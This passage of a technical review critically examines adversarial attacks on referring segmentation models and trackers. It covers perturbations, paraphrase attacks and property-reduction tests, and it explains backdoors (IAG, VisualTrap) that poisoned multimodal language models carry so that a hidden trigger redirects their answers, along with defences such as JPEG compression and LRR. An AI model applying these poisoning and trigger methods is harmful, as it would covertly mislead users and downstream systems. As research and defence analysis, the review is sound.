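### Computing a perturbation for unknown words

The attacker has the model's parameters and wants an empty mask for anything a user might type about the picture. For each object, the attacker picks one stand-in expression, such as "the parked car", "the moving car" and "the cyclist" in the street scene. Chen and colleagues found that running PGD on the picture with the losses for all the stand-ins added together often fits the stand-ins too closely, so the model finds the object again when the user words the request differently.

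Their method, MBA, therefore optimises in two opposite directions:

1. The text encoder turns each stand-in into vectors.
2. PGD takes small steps that change the picture so that the masks for all the stand-ins become emptier.
3. After every ten of these steps, the attacker shifts the text vectors slightly in the direction that brings the objects back.
4. PGD continues on the picture, now against the harder text vectors.

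At the end the attacker throws the shifted vectors away and keeps only the picture. With $E_k$ as the vectors of stand-in $k$ and $\rho_k$ as the shift, the whole problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{\rho_1,\dots,\rho_K}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal L\big(f(x+\delta,\;E_k+\rho_k)\big).$$

The loss $\mathcal L$ is large when the mask contains an object. For models built on SAM, which give object pixels positive values and background pixels negative ones, it is the squared amount by which each pixel's value exceeds −10. A pixel at 5 contributes 225, a pixel at −4 contributes 36, and a pixel below −10 contributes nothing. The attack therefore keeps lowering a pixel's value after the pixel has left the mask, which leaves some margin if a different wording raises the value again.

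The vectors that encode a sentence can be changed in small steps, unlike its words, though the shifted vectors may not correspond to any real sentence. The hope is that an adversarial picture that still works with the shifted vectors will also work when the sentence is reworded.

The text perturbation is weak, though. Each update moves a value by 0.01, and the limit is 0.2. Chen and colleagues mention only ten iterations per image. If these are text updates, a value can move by at most 0.1, half the limit. If they are image updates, the text changes only once.

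### Success on new wordings

Chen and colleagues took 750 pictures from each of RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg. They computed the perturbations with one stand-in expression per object and tested them on the remaining expressions, about four per stand-in. The perturbation budget was 16/255, twice VEIL's. EVF-SAM and EVF-SAM2 add a joint encoder for pictures and text to SAM and SAM 2, while DMMI doesn't use SAM.

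The table gives success rates in per cent on RefCOCO. Attack-SAM and SRA are earlier attacks designed for settings where the user clicks on an object. SegPGD is an earlier attack on ordinary segmentation that weights each pixel by whether the model still classifies it correctly.

| Attack | EVF-SAM | EVF-SAM2 | DMMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-SAM | 5.43 | 0.79 | – |
| SRA | 5.98 | 0.68 | – |
| SegPGD, one expression | 34.76 | 16.89 | 34.38 |
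| SegPGD, one expression per object | 45.14 | 26.18 | 55.51 |
| Plain PGD, one expression | 36.61 | 15.97 | 43.07 |
| Plain PGD, one expression per object | 81.72 | 26.39 | 65.97 |
| MBA | 84.06 | 34.55 | 71.02 |

Most of the gain on EVF-SAM and DMMI comes from using several stand-ins, which needs no new method. Shifting the text vectors adds about 2 points on EVF-SAM, 5 to 6 on DMMI and 8 on EVF-SAM2, with similar gains on the other two datasets.

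Even the difference between using one stand-in and several isn't purely about wording. With a single stand-in, such as "the parked car", the test also includes expressions for the moving car and the cyclist, which the attacker never tried to erase, so some of the failures are failures to hide a different object. Chen and colleagues don't give separate scores for new wordings of the same object, which would show how far a perturbation tied to one phrase transfers.

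It is also doubtful that MBA works by imitating rewordings, at least on the two SAM-based models. Chen and colleagues tried shifting different vectors inside these models. Shifting only the text vectors, which is the closest equivalent to changing the words, gave 80.58 per cent on EVF-SAM and 27.11 on EVF-SAM2, about the same as shifting nothing. Shifting the combined prompt that enters SAM's decoder, or the text and image inputs of the joint encoder together, worked better, but this may simply make the perturbation more robust in general. The gain on DMMI fits the rewording explanation better.

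The attacks designed for clicks failed almost completely, but AUV, which was trained with masks, also worked with phrases on SAM 3, most likely through the shared image encoder. The difference may arise because EVF-SAM also passes the image through its joint encoder, which an attack computed for clicks does not target.

Chen and colleagues credit SAM 2's memory for EVF-SAM2's resistance. That seems unlikely, since a single photograph has no earlier frames for the memory to use. A different image encoder is a simpler explanation.

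The success rates depend heavily on the budget. For DMMI on RefCOCOg, MBA succeeded for 63.46 per cent of expressions at 16/255 but only 30.57 per cent at 8/255, the budget VEIL uses. MBA's advantage also nearly disappeared at 8/255, where SegPGD with several expressions reached 29.19 per cent.

### A success rate that counts pixels

In these success rates, Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful if the mask produced under attack has fewer than 30 per cent as many pixels as the true mask. The measure ignores the position of the pixels, so it doesn't show whether the model found the right object.

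Suppose the parked car covers 10,000 pixels, the moving car 8,000 and the cyclist 2,000, and the expression is "the parked car".

| Mask under attack (invented example) | Pixel ratio | Overlap with the true mask (IoU) | Counts as a success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| A quarter of the parked car | 25% | 25% | Yes |
| The whole cyclist | 20% | 0% | Yes |
| The whole moving car | 80% | 0% | No |

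The last row would be the most useful result for an attacker who wants a tracker to follow the wrong car, but it counts as a failure. Counting it as a failure is reasonable for an attack that aims at an empty mask, but the success rate then doesn't measure how often the model picked another object.

On RefCOCO+, MBA failed for 29.86 per cent of expressions on DMMI, so the masks for those expressions had at least 30 per cent of the right number of pixels. If they had all lain inside the right object, the average overlap with the true mask over all expressions would have been at least 8.96 per cent. It was 7.26 per cent, so some of the masks must have covered pixels outside the object. The attack may not have caused this, because DMMI also makes ordinary mistakes and the results include no scores for it on clean pictures.

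A third measure compares the area outside the mask with an empty picture. It is of little use because most of a photograph is background. Attack-SAM hardly works on EVF-SAM but still scores 88.95 out of 100 on RefCOCO, compared with 98.65 for MBA.

For a referring tracker, the same method could make the parked car disappear whatever the user calls it. Making the moving car appear in its place would probably be harder, as with the permuted boxes on MiniGPT-v2, because the model must still distinguish "the car by the kerb" from "the moving car". Chen and colleagues didn't attempt this.

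### Words that the picture makes unnecessary

The words can also change while the image stays the same. People often describe an object in more detail than necessary, and a model may rely on the extra detail. *Adversarial Testing for Visual Grounding via Image-Aware Property Reduction* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2024) removes some of the properties from a description and checks whether the model still finds the same object.

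Whether a property can be dropped from a phrase depends on the other objects in the picture. For "the white parked car on the left", the table counts the objects that fit each shorter phrase in the usual street scene and in two variations of it. A phrase is a fair test only if it fits exactly one object.

| Phrase | Two white cars on the left, one parked | The moving car is red | A second white car is parked on the right |
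|---|---|---|---|
| the white parked car on the left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the parked car on the left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the white parked car | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| the white car on the left | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| the car | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In the usual scene, "white" and "on the left" can both be removed because they also describe the moving car, but "parked" has to stay. If the moving car is red, "parked" can be removed as long as "white" stays. The sentence is the same in each scene, so no rule based on grammar or word frequency could identify the removable words.

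Chang and colleagues automate this in a tool called PEELING. ChatGPT, given ten worked examples, splits the expression into an object and its properties. The tool then forms shorter phrases from the object alone or with some of its properties. For each phrase, it asks a model that answers questions about pictures how many such objects there are, whether there is more than one, and whether any of them is a reflection. It keeps the phrase only if the model counts one object and answers no to the other two questions. Chang and colleagues inspected 500 expressions from each of the three RefCOCO datasets by hand and found that 46.2 per cent contained an unnecessary property.

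PEELING then makes the phrase harder by translating it into German and back, replacing a word with a synonym and adding a typing error, which produces expressions such as "blue hamdbag". The headline results include these changes, so the next table separates their effect. It gives the accuracy, in per cent, of OFA-VG, the only model Chang and colleagues tested. The two middle columns are calculated from the relative losses they report.

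| Dataset | Original expressions | Properties removed | Rewriting and typing errors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 89.3 | 76.3 | 73.6 | 68.0 |
| RefCOCO+ | 84.4 | 72.4 | 69.7 | 64.0 |
| RefCOCOg | 86.5 | 82.5 | 79.8 | 72.7 |

Removing properties raised the failure rate from 10.7 to 23.7 per cent on RefCOCO and from 15.6 to 27.6 per cent on RefCOCO+, but only from 13.5 to 17.5 per cent on RefCOCOg. For comparison, adding random noise to the pictures lowered accuracy on RefCOCO only to 84.8 per cent.

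The comparison isn't quite fair to the model, because the first column covers the complete test sets while the shortened phrases come only from expressions with something to remove. Part of the difference may therefore come from the choice of pictures. A better baseline would be the model's accuracy on the full versions of the same expressions.

### Did the phrase still mean the same object?

A senior researcher and two doctoral students checked random samples of 100 finished tests per dataset, three times. On average, 92.1 per cent of the tests still identified the original object. The other 8 per cent or so were faulty, so wrong answers on them should not count against a model.

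On RefCOCO and RefCOCO+, removing properties cost 12 to 13 points, which is more than faulty tests are likely to explain. The 4 points lost on RefCOCOg could come entirely from such tests. (The check covered the finished tests, typing errors included, so the share of faulty phrases after property removal alone may be smaller.)

Retraining appeared to help a lot. Chang and colleagues trained OFA-VG further on 80 per cent of the generated test cases and tested it on the remaining 20 per cent. Accuracy rose from 68.1 to 80.5 per cent on RefCOCO, from 64.0 to 86.9 on RefCOCO+ and from 72.9 to 91.8 on RefCOCOg.

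The last two results are suspiciously good, because they exceed the model's accuracy on the original, easier expressions. Chang and colleagues split the tests at random, and these datasets contain several expressions for the same object. The model may have trained on "the parked car" and then been tested on "the white car by the kerb" in the same photograph, with the same correct box. Splitting by photograph would rule this out. Chang and colleagues also don't report how the retrained model did on the original expressions, so it is unclear whether retraining made it less accurate on those.

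### Is it impractical to change the query?

Bouzidi and colleagues did not alter the query in VEIL because doing so is "neither practical nor sufficiently stealthy". This reasoning is convincing when a person types the query and sees it on the screen, since they would notice if "parked" turned into "moving". An attacker who has only tampered with a recording also cannot change words that someone will type later.

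It is less convincing for a digital attack on a running system. VEIL's attacker replaces frames between the camera and the tracker, and someone with that access may well be able to replace a short text string too. The user may also never see the final query, for instance when a language model chooses the phrases for SAM 3, so a change at that point would be hard to spot.

A harmful change can also look natural. In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) searched for paraphrases that keep a query's meaning but make the mask worse. They tested six versions of three models that segment objects from indirect requests, such as a question about what a girl might be using to eat her dessert. SPARTA turns the query into a vector with a text autoencoder, a pair of networks that convert sentences to vectors and back. It samples nearby vectors, turns them into sentences and uses reinforcement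 learning to move towards those that produce the worst masks. The attacker doesn't need the segmentation model's parameters, but must query the model many times and know the true mask.

For 23 to 45 per cent of queries, depending on the model and dataset, SPARTA found an accepted paraphrase that reduced the mask's overlap with the true one by at least a tenth. The share rose to between 40 and 69 per cent when Zinkovich and colleagues took the most harmful paraphrase found by any method they tried.

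These numbers make the danger look greater than it is. A drop of a tenth, for instance from 0.80 to 0.72, still leaves the mask on the right object. The automatic check on meaning was also lenient, since human judgements of 310 pairs showed that only 67 per cent of the paraphrases it accepted were valid. Still, asking a language model for paraphrases, with no optimisation, caused a drop of this size for 17 to 25 per cent of queries. These percentages are based on the worst accepted paraphrase for each query, so a typical one does less harm, but a user might type any of them by chance.

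Attacking only pixels is therefore reasonable in VEIL's main scenario, but the wording still matters because users vary their words even without an attacker.

### Referring trackers and ordinary rewording

Refer-KITTI-V2 is the closest thing to a paraphrase test for trackers, though it uses clean video. Zhang and colleagues started from 2,719 expressions built from templates and had GPT-3.5 write four variations of each. Of 10,041 distinct candidates, they discarded 4.2 per cent for errors of meaning, 16.9 per cent as ambiguous and 8.8 per cent as unnatural. A robustness test that used such paraphrases without checking them would give the tracker a wrong or ambiguous instruction about a fifth of the time.

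Trackers designed for referring expressions score much lower on Refer-KITTI-V2 than on the original dataset. TellTrack, the tracker that Huang and colleagues propose, drops from a HOTA of 55.63 to 37.67, and iKUN drops from 48.84 to 10.32. FairMOT and ByteTrack, two ordinary trackers adapted to the task, barely drop, but they score below 25 on both datasets. Zhang and colleagues attribute TempRMOT's similar drop mainly to the richer language. But Refer-KITTI-V2 also includes three videos that were excluded from the original as too complex, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of wording alone.

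Comparisons within Refer-KITTI-V2 are more informative. Zhang and colleagues separately scored its implicit expressions, which include negations such as "pedestrians lacking hair" and roundabout descriptions such as "the ego car is positioned after the black cars". On these expressions, TempRMOT had a HOTA of 22.47, compared with 35.04 on the whole test set, and found only about 12 per cent of the true boxes. TransRMOT's HOTA was 20.41. The paper gives no separate score for negations, so it is unclear whether negation or indirect phrasing caused the low scores.

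Varied training data seem to help. Two people wrote 80 new expressions for four test videos, without templates or a language model. The tracker scored 30.09 on these expressions when trained only on the human-written expressions of Refer-KITTI-V2, and 37.90 when the GPT-3.5 paraphrases were added. The paraphrases also gave it far more expressions to learn from, so the gain may come partly from quantity as well as variety.

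None of these tests involved an attack. A search found no tests of referring trackers on paraphrased, negated or mistaken expressions while the video is under attack. It is therefore unknown whether rewording a query would let a user avoid VEIL, or whether a tracker that already struggles with a phrase is easier to mislead.

Refer-KITTI-V2 would make the paraphrase test fairly easy to run. Many of its expressions come in groups with the same referents, so a researcher could compute VEIL for one wording and score the tracker on the others. Each wording would also need a score on clean video, because a low HOTA under attack might only mean that the tracker fails on that wording even without the attack. The dataset's labels could also replace PEELING's question-answering model. Zhang and colleagues labelled properties such as colour, position and action on each object frame by frame, and found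 the referents of a template expression by selecting the boxes with all the required labels. A shorter phrase is a fair test if it selects the same boxes in every frame. That rule also works for expressions with several referents, and for "parked", which a model can't reliably determine from a single photograph.

Expressions that mistakenly describe something not in the video need a different attack. If a user asks for "the red parked car" and the only parked car is white, the correct output is empty, so an attack that erases objects would make the tracker look more accurate. Only an attack that makes the tracker output a wrong object could do harm. Refer-KITTI-V2 includes such expressions, but Zhang and colleagues don't score them separately, even on clean frames.

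## A backdoor that makes a model locate the attacker's object

In the attacks described so far, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and searches for an input that makes it fail. In a backdoor attack, the attacker interferes with the training so that the model learns a hidden behaviour, which appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The attacker then does not need PGD when the model is in use, because the model has already learned to respond to the trigger.

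*IAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a backdoor for multimodal language models that write box coordinates as text. They assume the attacker fine-tunes a public model on partly poisoned data and uploads it to a site such as Hugging Face, where users download models without much security screening. A user who tries the model on ordinary pictures finds that it works well. The attacker must later add the trigger to a picture that the user's system processes, but doesn't need to know what the user will ask. IAG works on single images, not videos.

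### Turning a description into a pattern

The attacker describes the chosen object in words, such as "the moving car". The text encoder of an unaltered model turns the description into vectors $z$. A U-Net, a network that shrinks a picture in stages and enlarges it again, takes the picture $x$ and these vectors and produces a faint pattern $r$ of the same size as the picture:

$$r=G(x,z),\qquad x'=x+r .$$

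The grounding model then receives the altered picture $x'$ and the user's request.

The training data come from ordinary grounding datasets, in which each picture has several labelled objects. For 5 per cent of the pictures, the attacker picks one object as the hidden target, uses a question about a different object and replaces the answer with the target's box. In the street scene, the question might be "the parked car" and the U-Net's description "the moving car". The answer would then be "the moving car" with the coordinates 300, 520, 420 and 640, on a scale from 0 to 1000. The other pictures keep their correct answers and get no pattern.

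The attacker trains the U-Net and the grounding model together, with the loss

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{clean}}+\mathcal L_{\text{poisoned}}+0.5\,\big(\mathcal L_{\text{pix}}+0.05\,\mathcal L_{\text{LPIPS}}\big).$$

The first two terms, the language part, are low when the model gives the correct answer on clean pictures and the target's box on poisoned ones. The terms in brackets keep the pattern faint. $\mathcal L_{\text{pix}}$ is the average change to a pixel value, and LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look by comparing their features in an image network.

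A fixed trigger can only correspond to a target that the attacker chose during training. TrojVLM makes a model insert predetermined text into its answers, according to *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026). Fixed triggers don't suit grounding, because every new picture contains different objects. IAG instead hides a pattern in the picture, which a U-Net generates from a description of the attacker's object. Similar descriptions have similar vectors, so the U-Net can often produce a working pattern for a description that never occurred in training. Li and colleagues adapted TrojVLM for comparison by giving it many fixed triggers and using the one whose target was closest in meaning to the description. This version succeeded in 45.2 per cent of cases on RefCOCO, compared with 66.9 per cent for IAG on the same model.

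### One picture, four hidden requests

In one example, the picture is a web page and the user asks, "What is the location of man?" The correct box is 680, 93, 980, 370 (left, top, right, bottom). The table shows what the model returned for four hidden descriptions.

| Attacker's description | Box in the model's answer |
|---|---|
| a group of animals | 666, 654, 994, 989 |
| woman with her hands on the table | 341, 647, 597, 882 |
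| AntiVirus | 168, 88, 671, 634 |
| bottom left news | 6, 641, 329, 995 |

None of these boxes overlaps the man's.

The answers also contain an obvious clue to the attack, because the model names the object it has located. The first answer begins with "animals" although the user asked for a man. A person reading the answer would notice the mismatch, and a program could detect it by comparing the name with the request. A robot that reads only the coordinates would miss it. An attacker could probably remove the clue by training the model to repeat the user's words, but Li and colleagues don't test this.

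### Success rates and clean accuracy

An attack succeeds if the model's box has an IoU above 0.5 with the target's box. For ShowUI, a set of web page screenshots, it succeeds if the centre of the model's box lies inside the target. Flickr30k Entities consists of photographs with phrases taken from their captions. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, along with the accuracy of the unaltered model and then the backdoored model on clean pictures.

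| Dataset | LLaVA-1.5-7B: success | Accuracy | InternVL-2.5-8B: success | Accuracy | Ferret-7B: success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 58.9 | 82.1 → 80.7 | 66.9 | 90.3 → 89.5 | 48.9 | 87.5 → 85.3 |
| RefCOCO+ | 54.7 | 69.6 → 71.4 | 68.1 | 85.2 → 84.1 | 40.7 | 80.8 → 78.5 |
| RefCOCOg | 47.3 | 78.0 → 77.6 | 50.2 | 86.7 → 84.6 | 35.3 | 83.9 → 81.7 |
| Flickr30k Entities | 40.0 | 75.4 → 73.2 | 45.8 | 81.9 → 80.3 | 53.8 | 80.4 → 77.5 |
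| ShowUI | 25.7 | 63.7 → 61.0 | 32.3 | 76.7 → 75.7 | 34.7 | 79.0 → 77.7 |

The backdoor is more effective than these rates suggest, because the model sometimes misses the target even when a user openly asks for it. On RefCOCO, the backdoored InternVL finds 89.5 per cent of objects when asked openly and 66.9 per cent when the request is hidden, or about three quarters as many. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the many targets that the model never saw in training. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When the attack had to produce one of 1,000 fixed sentences, all seen in training, it succeeded in 95 per cent of cases.

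Li and colleagues put the loss of clean accuracy at under 3 per cent, and every entry in the table is within that limit. Ferret lost more on RefCOCO+ test B (4.2 points) and Flickr30k Entities (4.0 points). InternVL also lost 4.3 points on MMBench, a general test of questions about pictures, though fine-tuning on grounding data might have caused that loss even without a backdoor. A user would hardly notice such losses without an unaltered copy of the model for comparison.

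IAG had the highest success rate in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and photograph dataset. The exception was RefCOCOg with InternVL, where Imperio, an earlier backdoor adapted from image classification, reached 52.4 per cent against IAG's 50.2. Imperio computes its pattern from the description alone. On the three RefCOCO datasets with LLaVA and InternVL, IAG led Imperio by at most 4.3 points. Encoding the description therefore seems to account for most of IAG's success there, and fitting the pattern to the picture matters more on harder material. On ShowUI with InternVL, for instance, IAG reached 32.3 per cent and Imperio 16.0.

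The pattern is faint, but only slightly fainter than it has to be. On RefCOCO it changes pixel values by about 6 or 7 steps out of 255 on average, whereas VEIL's limit of 8 is a maximum. Doubling the weight of the appearance terms made the pattern about a fifth weaker and lowered success from 66.9 to 48.7 per cent. Li and colleagues infer from image-quality scores that people won't see the pattern, but they report no test with viewers.

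The IAG paper also compares its backdoor with PGD on an unaltered InternVL. PGD hit the target in only 5.4 per cent of cases on RefCOCO, less than the 8.1 per cent achieved by picking an object at random. This comparison overstates the backdoor's advantage. PGD took 50 steps, each one fiftieth of the budget, so a pixel value could reach its limit only by moving in the same direction at every step. With the same budget but a better loss, MissClick hit its targets about half the time on models that operate a screen.

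The backdoor's clearer advantage is speed. IAG adds at most 60 milliseconds per picture, while VEIL needs many seconds per frame.

### Eight defences against IAG

Li and colleagues tested eight defences on InternVL. Two of them, Spectral Signature and Beatrix, look for unusual features shared by poisoned examples. The others include filters that take the mean or median over 3×3 pixels, and PAR, which was designed for backdoors in image and text encoders and retrains the model while disturbing its image vectors.

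| Defence | RefCOCO+: success | Accuracy | RefCOCOg: success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1 | 84.1 | 50.2 | 84.6 |
| Spectral Signature | 67.5 | 83.2 | 50.8 | 84.8 |
| Beatrix | 67.2 | 82.9 | 54.2 | 83.2 |
| Mean filter | 68.2 | 83.5 | 49.1 | 82.1 |
| Median filter | 68.5 | 84.5 | 48.5 | 82.7 |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 61.6 | 72.8 | 41.4 | 82.0 |
| Retraining on clean data | 63.9 | 84.2 | 47.2 | 84.1 |
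| Storing parameters as 8-bit integers | 67.5 | 83.6 | 50.1 | 83.6 |
| PAR | 67.8 | 83.2 | 50.9 | 82.6 |

JPEG compression was the most effective defense. Li and colleagues dismiss it because it lowers accuracy too much, which is true on RefCOCO+ but not on RefCOCOg, where attack success fell by 8.8 points and accuracy by only 2.6. The large accuracy loss on the other datasets is odd, since quality 75 is a common setting for photographs. Even so, IAG withstands compression far better than MissClick's perturbations did.

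Spectral Signature is of little use to a victim who downloads a finished model, because it works by cleaning the training data, which the victim doesn't have.

A second model from an unrelated source might be a better check. When Li and colleagues trained only the U-Net and left InternVL unaltered, the patterns succeeded in 4.2 per cent of cases on RefCOCO. An unaltered model would therefore probably return the man's box, and the disagreement between the two models would signal a problem. Li and colleagues didn't test this defence.

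### A bound with unmeasured assumptions

Li and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for why the attack works. They define a margin $\Delta$, the logarithm of the target answer's probability minus the logarithm of the combined probability of all other answers. The attack succeeds if the margin is at least zero. Their bound is

$$\Delta_{\text{attacked}}\ \ge\ \Delta_{\text{clean}}+m\varepsilon\gamma-C\varepsilon^2 ,$$

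with probability at least $1-\eta$. Here $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the pattern, $m$ measures how strongly the pattern moves the model's internal vector, $\gamma$ measures how well that movement points towards the target answer, and $C$ covers the error of treating the model as linear. With invented values of $m\gamma=10$ and $C=5$, a pattern of size 1 raises the margin by at least 5. At size 2 the guaranteed gain is zero.

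The bound rests on three stated assumptions:

- The U-Net's patterns stay within the size limit and within a set of patterns that the description determines.
- The internal vector changes almost linearly with small changes to the picture.
- For a share of at least $1-\eta$ of inputs, the change points towards the target answer, with a cosine of at least $\gamma$.

Li and colleagues didn't measure any of these or any of the constants. The third assumption nearly amounts to assuming that the attack works. The proof also requires the pattern to move the internal vector by at least $m\varepsilon$, but the stated assumptions only set a maximum on how far it can move. The bound therefore describes conditions under which such an attack would succeed and can't be used to predict a success rate.

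### VisualTrap and the location of a patch

In *VisualTrap*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a simpler trigger against models that operate a screen. They put a 20-by-20-pixel patch of random noise at a random position in 10 per cent of the grounding examples and change the correct answer to that position. The model learns to click on the patch whatever the instruction. The attacker needs to poison only part of the training data and doesn't have to run the training.

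The attack's success rate averaged 94.1 per cent on Qwen2-VL-2B and 94.8 per cent on the 7B version, with almost no change in clean accuracy. The rate was still between 72.5 and 98.4 per cent after further training on clean phone and web tasks, which adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Retraining on clean grounding data had little effect on the backdoor if the poisoned training had changed the image encoder. Ye and colleagues caution that retraining all the parameters might erase the backdoor.

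VisualTrap is easier for the model to learn than IAG because its trigger marks the target's location. The attacker has to put the patch on the desired object but doesn't need to control the rest of the image. IAG's pattern covers the whole image and depends on that image's content, so the attacker must alter the finished image digitally.

### Backdoors in trackers

A search found no backdoors for multi-object trackers, including referring trackers. The closest work is on trackers that follow a single object, which the user marks in the first frame.

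Li, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking*, trained trackers so that a small black-and-white square strongly changes the image features. When the square appeared only in the first frame, the overlap score of the backdoored SiamFC++ tracker fell from 62.73 to 18.78. One frame is enough because these trackers compare every later frame with the object's appearance in the first. An unaltered tracker scored 59.79 with the same square, so the square did little harm by itself. The attack also worked with a printed square stuck to a person and to a tablet.

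*BadTrack* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) poisons only the training videos. It places the trigger in the background near the object and leaves the labels correct, so the tracker learns to associate the trigger with the background. The tracker then loses objects that carry the trigger. The attack lowered the score of OSTrack, a transformer tracker, from 68.85 to 17.49. *Poison-Only and Targeted Backdoor Attack Against Visual Object Tracking* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2025) also controls the size and path of the tracker's bounding box.

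The nearest parallel to IAG for identities is *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Dynamic Triggers against Person Re-identification* (2022), which targets models that match people across pictures. Its trigger depends on a chosen person, and the backdoored model misidentifies anyone carrying the trigger as that person.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) attacked SAM 2 and related models, which don't accept text prompts. Ordinary backdoor training made SAM 2 return an empty mask in only 3.5 per cent of frames with point prompts. Their method first trains the image encoder to give all frames with the trigger nearly the same features, then trains the mask decoder to output an empty mask for those features. This raised the success rate to 93.0 per cent with point prompts, but only to 48.3 per cent with mask prompts, which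 give the model much more information about the object. Five defences, including pruning and retraining on clean data, left the success rate with point prompts between 91.5 and 98.2 per cent.

### What a trigger would have to survive in a video

Suppose the attacker wants a referring tracker to follow the moving car when the user asks for "the left cars which are parked". A VisualTrap-style sticker on the moving car would travel with it, but would look smaller at a distance and could blur or disappear behind other objects. In Zhang, Sun and colleagues' tests with point prompts, the per-frame success rate fell from 91.8 per cent to 76.4 when the trigger was half the size, 73.8 with motion blur, and 68.1 when three quarters of the trigger was covered. The trigger was present in every frame, so these tests don't show what happens after it disappears. Training can prepare the backdoor for some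 of these changes. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) scales the trigger to the object, and *DETOUR* (2026) varies its viewpoint, size and position.

A pattern over the whole frame avoids the problem of distance, but it has to survive video compression, and nobody has tested whether IAG's pattern does. IAG takes 60 milliseconds per picture, so the attacker could just keep up with KITTI's ten frames a second. Imperio's results suggest that the attacker could use less computation by creating a single pattern for "the moving car" once and adding it to every frame.

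The trigger must also work consistently across frames. TransRMOT already has a query for each car, so the backdoor would have to keep the parked car's referring score low and the moving car's high. If it failed in some frames, the box would flicker between the cars, and an operator might notice. A trigger in the first frame alone would probably not be enough, because TransRMOT updates its queries in every frame and keeps no fixed representation of the object. TempRMOT's track memory could weaken the effect of a brief trigger and prolong that of a longer one.

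YesTrack may be the easiest referring tracker to attack this way, because its yes-or-no judgements come from a general model that people download ready-made. Cropping out each candidate would cut up a pattern computed for the whole frame, but a sticker on the moving car would stay inside the car's crop.

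## Repairing attacked frames with help from text

The smoothing and noise filters tried against FADE alter the whole frame regardless of what it shows. LRR (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2024) instead rebuilds each incoming frame from recent frames and a word for the target, such as "car", and passes only the rebuilt frame to the tracker. It works well against attacks computed without taking it into account, but the text accounts for only a small part of the recovery. All the results come from single-object trackers, which start from a marked box rather than a user's description and don't keep identity numbers.

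### A colour for every position and time

A perturbed pixel usually resembles the pixels around it and the same spot in recent frames. LRR uses both to estimate the pixel's clean colour. It represents the recent frames as a function that gives a colour at any position and time, including between pixels.

An encoder first computes a feature vector $z_q$ for each pixel position $q$ across the recent frames. A small network then estimates the colour at position $p$ in each of those frames:

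$$c(p)=\sum_{q\in\mathcal N(p)} w_q\,f_{\text{space}}\big(z_q,\operatorname{dist}(p,q)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal N(p)$ is the set of pixels around $p$, and the weights $w_q$ depend only on the positions. The result $c(p)$ is a list with one colour per frame. A second network combines the list into one colour at time $\tau$:

$$\hat V(p,\tau)=\sum_{s} v_s\,f_{\text{time}}\big(c_s(p),\operatorname{dist}(\tau,s)\big),$$

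where $s$ runs over the recent frames and the weights $v_s$ depend on the times. Separating space from time saves work. With 3×3 neighbours and five frames, each pixel needs about 14 network evaluations instead of 45.

### Choosing where to read

Reading this function at the original pixel positions already gives a repaired frame. LRR also moves each reading point slightly:

$$\hat I_t(p)=\hat V\big((p,t)+\Delta_p\big),\qquad \Delta=R(Z,z_{\text{text}}).$$

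The network $R$ computes the offsets $\Delta$ from the current frame's pixel features $Z$ and a text vector $z_{\text{text}}$. To choose the text vector, LRR encodes the marked target from the first frame with CLIP's image encoder, then picks the closest vector from those for a list of category names. It attaches this vector to the features of every pixel.

Suppose the user marks the parked car, and the closest category is "car". In frame 20, an attacker has raised one grey value on the bonnet from 200 to 208. The first network estimates the value at that spot in the last five frames as 201, 199, 202, 200 and 206. If the second network averaged these with weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the result would be about 203, which removes more than half of the attacker's change. (The numbers are invented, and the real networks learn a more complicated rule.) The offset might then move the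 reading point from (120, 80) to (120.3, 79.8), which disturbs an attack pattern computed for the exact pixel grid. Moving the points is not enough by itself, as *IRAD* reports that basic resampling of still images gives only partial protection and noticeably lowers clean accuracy.

Chen and colleagues trained LRR on about 490,000 short sequences, which they perturbed with a single gradient step. The loss is the average difference between the rebuilt colours and the clean ones. It doesn't measure whether the rebuilt frame matches the text, so the text can help only if knowing the category makes the clean colours easier to predict. Adding a term that rewarded similarity to the marked target didn't clearly help.

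### Accuracy with and without the repair

The main tests use SiamRPN++, a tracker that searches for the marked target in a region around its last position, with either ResNet-50 or MobileNetV2 as its image network. Among the attacks, RTAA computes a new perturbation for each frame in ten steps, with a budget of 10/255. CSA uses a trained network to generate perturbations, SPARK steers the tracker along a false path, and IoU Attack adds noise until the predicted box overlaps too little with the correct one.

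The table gives precision on UAV123, a set of 123 drone videos. Precision is the percentage of frames in which the centre of the predicted box is close to the true centre.

| Attack | ResNet-50: no defence | LRR | Relative gain | MobileNetV2: no defence | LRR | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 79.3 | – | 80.3 | 79.1 | – |
| RTAA | 41.2 | 77.7 | 89% | 39.3 | 78.7 | 100% |
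| IoU Attack | 70.5 | 78.6 | 11% | 66.2 | 75.9 | 15% |
| CSA | 46.5 | 81.8 | 76% | 42.2 | 76.2 | 81% |
| SPARK | 40.8 | 79.3 | 94% | 22.5 | 79.0 | 251% |

Chen and colleagues report a relative improvement of around 90 per cent on UAV123, apparently the average of the eight relative gains. Average precision rose from 46.2 to 78.4, close to the clean average of 79.9. The relative figure depends heavily on the SPARK attack on the MobileNetV2 version, where the attacked score was so low that the recovery counts as a 251 per cent gain. Without that case, the average relative gain is 67 per cent.

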